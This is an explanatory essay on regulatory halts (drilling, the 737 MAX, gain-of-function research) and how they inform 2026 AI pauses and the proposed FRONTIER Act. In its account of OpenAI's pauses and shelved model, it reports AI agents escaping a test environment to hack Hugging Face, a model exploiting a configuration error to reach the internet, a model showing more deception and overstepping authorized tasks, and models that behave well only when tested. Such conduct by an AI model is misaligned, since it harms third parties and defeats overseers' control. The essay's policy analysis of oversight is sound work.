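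This doesn't mean the moratorium did no economic harm. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium. The cleanup was the largest in American history, and it brought in a great deal of money and provided work for some of the boats and workers that the drillers no longer needed. Total employment can also rise while a particular shipyard fails. Still, the predicted collapse didn't happen, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts that interested parties make while a halt is in dispute. A halt on AI work would create no similar cleanup work, so its effects on employment could be quite different.

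### Two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

Nine years after Feldman's question about airplanes, regulators grounded an entire aircraft type. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets had crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the type before the United States did. On March 12, 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one the next day, when evidence emerged that the two flights had behaved alike.

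The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under its power to issue orders when an emergency affects air safety, and set no end date. All the planes had the same flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. A design flaw in one plane was therefore a flaw in all of them. Deepwater rigs differ in their equipment, crews and owners, so an accident on one is weaker evidence about the rest.

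The FAA lifted its Boeing 737 Max grounding order on November 18, 2020. Levin's Bloomberg article *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (2020) called the 20-month halt the longest grounding of a jetliner in U.S. history. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still pointed airlines to a separate directive that required "corrective action before further flight". Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors, move some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots also needed new training.

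Some of those repairs had nothing to do with the two crashes, because engineers going over the plane also found other problems, including with the wiring. Boeing had expected to return the planes to service in 2019, but that December the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. A fixed term of 80 days, or even a year, would have ended before the work was finished.

Flying (2020) reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticized the FAA's review and the agency's close ties with Boeing, while the agency's head expressed complete confidence in the plane. The FAA had also approved the original design. When the agency that missed a defect also judges the repair, outsiders need to be able to check its work.

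The later grounding was much shorter. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 planes with the same kind of panel. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing when the plane left the factory. The FAA approved an inspection procedure on January 24, and Alaska Airlines was flying the planes again two days later.

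It is easier to check a plane for missing bolts than to find out why a factory left out four of them. To address the factory's problems, the FAA used a different restriction, barring Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month until its quality control improved. The limit stayed at 38 until October 2025, about 21 months after the planes resumed flying.

### Research that could make viruses more dangerous

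In one kind of "gain-of-function" research, virologists alter a virus to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The worry is that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory. In January 2012, after two teams had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year.

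The US government paused new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause followed a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. The government also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily, but it could not force those working without federal funding to do so. Laboratories abroad with other funding could carry on.

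The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. That took more than three years and involved a long study of risks and benefits, recommendations from an advisory board and guidance from the White House. In December 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause, and a new review process for the riskiest proposals took its place. Officials later approved two bird flu projects under this process without announcing the decision. Some scientists objected to the secrecy, which made it hard for critics to tell how well the process worked.

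On May 5, 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. His executive order gave officials 120 days to write one. It also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which the 2014 pause had not covered. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH asked institutions to search their grants for affected work, and by summer it had suspended dozens of projects. The 120 days ran out in early September without a new policy. The suspension did not expire with the deadline, so officials faced no consequence for missing it.

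Scientists could not end either funding pause themselves and had to wait for the government to finish writing the rules. An AI halt that lasted "until standards exist" would put developers in the same position. Limiting the halt to federally funded work would also achieve little, because private companies pay for most frontier AI development.

### What the Constitution allows

Owners' two main constitutional complaints against a temporary halt are that the government took their property without paying for it and that it acted without giving them a fair hearing.

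The leading case on compensation is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from new houses was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe, so between 1981 and 1984 a regional agency imposed two moratoria, totaling 32 months, on nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that a total ban on using land is a taking, however short, so the government must always pay.

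The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts should weigh the facts of each case, including the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action. He reasoned that land regains its value when the ban ends, and that officials might rush their planning or skip it if they had to pay for every delay. He added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but declined to make that a rule. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had written the *Sloan* opinion on trading suspensions, dissented. He pointed out that other restrictions had followed the moratoria, so some owners had been unable to build for almost six years.

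The argument about value applies poorly to AI. A vacant lot is worth about as much after 32 months as before, whereas a frontier model kept off the market that long would be obsolete. A developer could therefore argue that a long halt permanently destroys its model's value. That claim would still be hard to win, because courts have generally protected land more strongly than other business assets, and a halt of 60 to 90 days would leave much of the model's value intact. The developer might also be free to sell its older models during the halt.

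The main case on hearings is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 law required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. A lower court ruled that the mine's operator was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the government may act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows.

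The mining law had several safeguards. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless the government had held an informal hearing at or near the mine. The law defined imminent danger as, in effect, a hazard that a reasonable person would not stay exposed to while somebody fixed it. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but held that individual mistakes didn't make the whole procedure unconstitutional.

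The Constitution leaves a good deal of room for a short AI halt, provided that any emergency order can be reviewed quickly. Feldman's drilling decision rested on an ordinary statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency decisions. Congress could write a different standard for AI, or order a halt itself, and a developer would then have to rely on the weaker constitutional arguments.

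### Who can end the halt

In the shortest of these halts, the affected company could meet the conditions for resuming through its own work. Alaska Airlines had a list of bolts to check. A drug company with a hold letter knows which certificate is missing and usually has good reason to send it quickly. Scientists in the gain-of-function pauses could do nothing comparable to end them. Where ending a halt depends on the government's own work, a law should probably set a date on which the halt lapses unless officials publish reasons for continuing it.

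Naming a defect also limits a halt to what the evidence supports. If testers found that one model would give usable instructions for making a pathogen, a regulator could halt that model until its safeguards withstood a specified set of attacks. To halt every frontier model for the same reason, the regulator would need evidence that the others shared the fault, perhaps because their developers used similar training methods or the same attack worked on all of them. The drilling order failed in court because it lacked that kind of evidence.

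Some of the dangers people worry about in AI can't be checked for as easily as a missing bolt. A model that has learned to behave well only when it is being tested might pass every test its developer runs after trying to fix it. A regulator could then set a condition that the developer can't reliably prove it has met, or accept a weaker one and let work resume with the danger perhaps still there. The FAA had a similar difficulty with Boeing's factory. It let the inspected planes fly but kept a limit on production, so it could hold back the company's growth without deciding that the whole problem had been solved.

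## AI pauses from the 2023 open letter to the halts of 2026

Before 2026, pauses in frontier AI development were mostly proposals. Between June and November of that year, one government department and two companies halted work for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. The earlier proposals help explain the form these halts took.

### Six months from March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month.

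The letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but there was no agreed measure of this, so a laboratory could not have known for certain whether the pause covered a planned training run. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts, but didn't say whether training could restart after six months if the rules weren't ready.

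If the laboratories refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No US official had clear authority to do that. Congress had authorized the SEC to suspend trading in a stock and the FAA to ground a plane, but it had passed nothing similar for AI training. That October, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization, only to make developers file reports on large training runs.

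Some critics thought six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter. In Time's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed a government moratorium of any length because, he argued, officials would be halting a technology they didn't understand. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

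### A failed test as the trigger

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a halt that would start with evidence about a particular model. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
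2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
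5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one the model originally failed.

The third step could break antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop making something may be forming a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids cartels in the United States, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids them in Europe. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts might not accept public safety as a defense. The agencies that enforce waiting periods for mergers could therefore sue AI companies for agreeing to pause.

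They suggested several ways to lower that risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, or a shared auditor could report a failed test so that rivals never spoke directly. They also said companies should avoid punishing a developer that stayed out. Neither author was an antitrust expert, and they declined to say whether a direct agreement would be illegal.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor and obey its findings, or pause because the law required it. The paper favors the shared auditor as a realistic option and says a legal requirement should eventually follow. It ranks the voluntary version last, since nobody could enforce it and a developer could design its tests so that its models passed.

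The hardest part was deciding what counts as failure, which the paper leaves open. It also notes that a developer might trigger a pause for commercial reasons, to catch up with the leader or hold rivals back. The paper concedes that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits because nobody had tried it.

### California's shutdown duty

California came closer to passing a law in 2024, when its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to make sure it could promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control, and to write down the conditions for a shutdown.

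The developer would have chosen those conditions, though the state's Attorney General could have sued over a violation that threatened public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

### Thirty days by request, 19 by order

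On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

The order also asked companies to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access to the models, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days can therefore be used to fix vulnerable software as well as to inspect the models. A power company, for example, could look for weaknesses in its own software and fix them before attackers had the same model. The period is as long as the initial wait for a merger or a drug trial, but participation is voluntary. Like any halt on release, the review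 does not stop developers from using the model internally.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

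Export controls let the department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Congress wrote these powers mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and they contain no test of whether a product is safe for Americans to use.

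Export controls are still convenient for a government that wants to act quickly. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, as it did with some of NVIDIA's chips in 2022. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also shields most such decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute Judge Feldman used to block the deepwater drilling moratorium. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have trouble making the drilling companies' argument that the halt was much broader than the evidence supported.

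Lawfare's article argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. The administration says its framework is voluntary, and the June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

The government is right about the text of the order, which lets a company release a model without showing it to anyone. But the critics' description seems closer to how companies are likely to behave, because a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days would think hard before refusing a review. A licensing law would at least specify what developers had to show, how long officials could take and where to appeal. The administration was still withholding the details of its testing framework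 as of early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Justice Brennan complained of much the same thing in 1978, when the SEC would not explain its trading suspensions.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's halts began after agents running on its models got out of a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately paused jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked the jobs one at a time before letting them resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

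A second trigger came from testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune called the resulting halt the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

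OpenAI described the halt on August 18. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. In the meantime, the company trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

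Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Setting that order is one practical way to address the worry that a halt would stop safety research along with everything else. Moving the jobs separately also let the halt end in stages, much as each Boeing 737 MAX could fly again once its airline had made the required repairs.

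OpenAI reported that the repairs caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision was probably due, since most of the document dated from 2023, but a framework is a weak constraint if the company can change the trigger just as a model reaches it. By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks after reporting that it couldn't rule out the critical level.

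OpenAI paused training again on September 20. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The company had itself judged its systems secure enough to restart, and it had to reconsider within about a month. The FAA's critics had a similar worry about the 737 MAX.

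The second pause was broader, covering the training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training.

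While the pause was under way, OpenAI proposed a more demanding condition for continuing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI called that a goal to work toward and admitted that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

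*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, divides OpenAI's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported two ways of stopping work during research. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

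Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. That would resemble the third step of the 2023 scheme and raise the same antitrust problem. Siddiqui noted that rivals might be hard to persuade, and that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. A company in that position may have commercial reasons to welcome a slower race, so competitors and regulators would want to see the evidence behind any pause it proposed.

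### A model that failed its tests

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

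This halt came closest of any in 2026 to the trigger that Alaga and Schuett proposed, because the developer held a model back after it failed a set of tests. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the result and decided what to do next, and other developers had no duty to stop similar work. The halt also had no end date. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month for a successor. For a single release, replacing a faulty model may be quicker than repairing it.

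### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Amodei disclosed a longer pause than OpenAI's, saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic began this halt because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft. No incident triggered the halt, and Amodei says the company acted "proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic itself decides whether it has made enough progress to end the halt. It will extend the delay if it isn't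 happy with its progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic also paused launches of new models, though it kept selling its existing ones. It adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Moving staff may matter more than the delay, because people who would have spent the six weeks improving the next model are now working on something else.

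Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The companies prefer the word "pacing", which Axios described as more anodyne, but Anthropic's delay was a halt.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The disagreement resembles the one over the 2023 letter, except that the halt is now about a quarter as long. Both could be right, since a six-week halt may set a developer back in a commercial race and still be too short to solve the technical problem.

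Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had been public for 11 days when it announced it, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Other news, or other parts of the essay that announced the delay, may have contributed, but the rise is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer's share price will always fall if it slows down.

### Europe's power over the market

The European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act, though it applies most clearly to sales. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including frontier models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

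The Act sets no fixed length for a restriction. Before imposing a restriction, the Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead, much as merger officials often accept the sale of part of a business. A developer therefore has a way to avoid or end a halt by offering specific safeguards.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but couldn't stop the kind of work that led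 to the incidents.

### How good a precedent 2026 is

The voluntary review and the five main halts differed in nearly every part:

| Halt | Trigger | Decision-maker | What stopped | Length | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review | A planned release | Developer, at the government's request | Wider release | Up to 30 days | End of the review |
| Anthropic's two top models | Export-control action | Commerce Department | Access to both models | June 12 to July 1 | Return of the models |
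| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in and possible critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of top models | September 20 to October 1 | Tighter security and no internet access in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | Release of one model | No end date | A later model took its place |
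| Anthropic's pretraining | A decision to raise its own standards | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress by January |

A frontier developer can evidently stop for days or weeks and recover. OpenAI paused twice in two months and still released a new flagship model in November. This weakens the claim that any halt would be ruinous, at least for halts this short. It is much weaker evidence about the six months that the 2023 signatories wanted, and no evidence about the years that Lifland has in mind. Short halts may also be tolerable partly because they cause so little delay, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six weeks suggests.

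In four of the five halts that took place, companies decided what triggered the halt, what it covered and how it would end. This is roughly the voluntary version that Alaga and Schuett liked least, but even less public. They had imagined developers publishing test results before a release, so that outsiders could object and press for a pause. OpenAI described its two-week August pause after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its delay after it had begun, so outsiders had little chance to influence either decision.

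Voluntary halts also tend to happen when stopping suits the company reasonably well. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep a model from getting onto the internet, including the risk of lawsuits. We don't know whether it would have stopped if the danger fell entirely on other people, or if a rival was about to overtake it. A law would matter most in those cases, and 2026 provides no example of either.

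The companies' engineering may be more useful to lawmakers than the timing of their halts. An order to halt does little if a developer can't find and stop every running copy of a model. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required that ability, and by late 2026 OpenAI had built a version of it for its research jobs. A legislature could now require every frontier developer to have a tested stop mechanism, even if lawmakers haven't yet decided when it should be used.

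The export-control halt showed that the US government can quickly take a model away from customers. But it has serious weaknesses as a precedent for future halts, because export-control law governs who may receive a technology and sets no standard for when an AI model is safe enough to return. The law may also not cover the most worrying work. If a developer kept a dangerous model in the United States and let only American staff use it, there might be no export to control. The FRONTIER Act would at least give the Commerce Department a power meant for AI.

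## The bills of 2026: emergency orders and open-ended pauses

By the fall of 2026, members of Congress had three proposals for halting AI work by law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model. A draft that Anthropic was circulating would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge first. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules.

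None of these bills has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It went to two U.S. House committees the same day, and neither had acted on it by early September.

### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so an order could apply to a model not yet available to customers.

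The Secretary must find that one of these activities presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give help that isn't publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
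- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already get elsewhere.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be close. A Secretary who found that a foreseeable and material risk already existed would apparently meet the test, even if the attack might be a year away. The surface-mining law in *Hodel* was stricter, since its test was whether a reasonable person would stay exposed to the hazard while somebody fixed it. The FRONTIER Act also doesn't specify how probable the disaster must be.

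The single-incident requirement is a more serious limit. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, which fits the second kind of behavior. But to halt OpenAI's work the next day under this bill, the Secretary would have needed to find that the models could foreseeably cause an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and could probably have argued that. It would be harder to stop a developer from using a model to design a stronger successor, because the danger would come mostly from a model that didn't exist yet. The bill lists "development" among the activities that can create a risk, but the Secretary would have to connect current research to one particular kind of disaster.

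The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the written finding must include an assessment that uses them. The Secretary can avoid this requirement by never publishing methods. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who could not block the order.

The Secretary would receive warnings from auditors and developers. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor. An auditor who determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Smaller frontier developers would have to report serious incidents but would not need an auditor. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to act on either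 kind of warning.

### What an order says and whom it binds

An order must name the models it covers, describe the practices that create the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger on its own, the order must say how. This would give the developer something like an FDA hold letter to work from. The Secretary may issue an order even when no fix is known yet.

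The order can cover all of a developer's work with a model or apply only to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and it can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. So a Secretary could forbid a developer to use a model to build its successor while letting safety researchers continue to test it, or allow its use only on computers with no internet connection. This would address much of the worry that a halt would also stop safety research.

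A developer couldn't get around an order by altering the model. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers any version made by changing the model's weights, including by further training or by merging it with another model. It also covers models developed after the order arrives if they are trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs. Without this clause, developers could pass much of the halted model's ability to a replacement through distillation, the common practice of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The Secretary would have to deal separately with any model distilled before the order arrived.

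The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so ignoring one prohibition for 45 days could cost $450 million. A company earning billions might accept that, but its executives would be less likely to accept the criminal penalty, which is up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order.

### From day 0 to day 135

The process begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, before making the full finding. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, though the bill doesn't say how long this should take. The Secretary can skip that step if the risk is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.

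Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1, 2027, and everyone uses all the time allowed:

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide on a request received on day 10 |
| 45 | April 15 | The provisional order lapses; last day to issue a final order |
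| 135 | July 14 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses |
| 225 | October 12 | Latest end of a first renewal |

A final order can be issued only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must decide that request first. At the hearing, the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order and share the information it relied on.

A developer can shorten the process by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on the first day and the Secretary rules against it on day 15, the provisional order lapses by day 22. A final order would have to be issued by then and would end no later than day 112.

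Under drug law, a clinical hold continues if the FDA misses its deadline. Under section 8 of the bill, however, if a developer has asked for a hearing and the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the halt ends and no final order can follow. This gives the department a strong reason to decide on time, but it also means that a dangerous model could return to use because a hearing officer fell behind.

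The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order over the same activity unless the facts are "materially different", a rule that addresses the problem in *SEC v. Sloan*. A final order is easier to extend, because the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding on the current facts. Three full renewals would keep a model halted for 405 days.

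The developer can also apply at any point to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The order must end if the developer has met the order's criteria or the danger has passed. A company with a simple fix to make might therefore resume work in a few weeks.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The halt continues during the suit unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, much the same standard as in the *Hornbeck* drilling case.

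A developer may therefore wait about 45 days to get a hearing before a judge. If the Secretary wants only a 45-day halt and never issues a final order, the developer may have no way to challenge the evidence in court. The public might not hear about the halt either. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but has to send provisional orders only to the developer and committees of Congress.

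### The case for the bill and the fear of abuse

The sponsors said very little about this power when they introduced the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists audits, incident reports and a single national standard, but doesn't mention emergency orders. It argues that the bill concentrates on a few large developers and spares startups. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect but capable of passing.

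The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June is a better argument for section 8. Section 8 would require a stated danger, a hearing and conditions for resuming. It would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

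That protection depends on the reason officials give. The clause covers actions that rest wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk. An official could still use export controls as before by saying that a model had to go offline because foreign nationals might obtain it. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

Critics can fairly object that the bill gives one political appointee a great deal of discretion. An unfriendly Secretary could use a 45-day halt to punish a company or help its rival. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Two changes would help without slowing the response to a real emergency. The department could publish a redacted version of each provisional order, and a judge could hear, within days, an urgent request to suspend one. Mine operators already had a right to an answer that quickly.

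Other objections date from June, when the sponsors released a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal workers to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Staffing matters a good deal for emergency orders, because the department would have about six weeks to understand a model and defend its conclusions at a hearing. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.

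The biggest fight was over state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill is narrower. It would block only new state duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

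### A threshold that can only go up

Most 2026 Claude models seem to fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and many used "considerably less", according to the Kaplan article as quoted by backslashN. It is unclear whether the bill counts operations the way Anthropic does.

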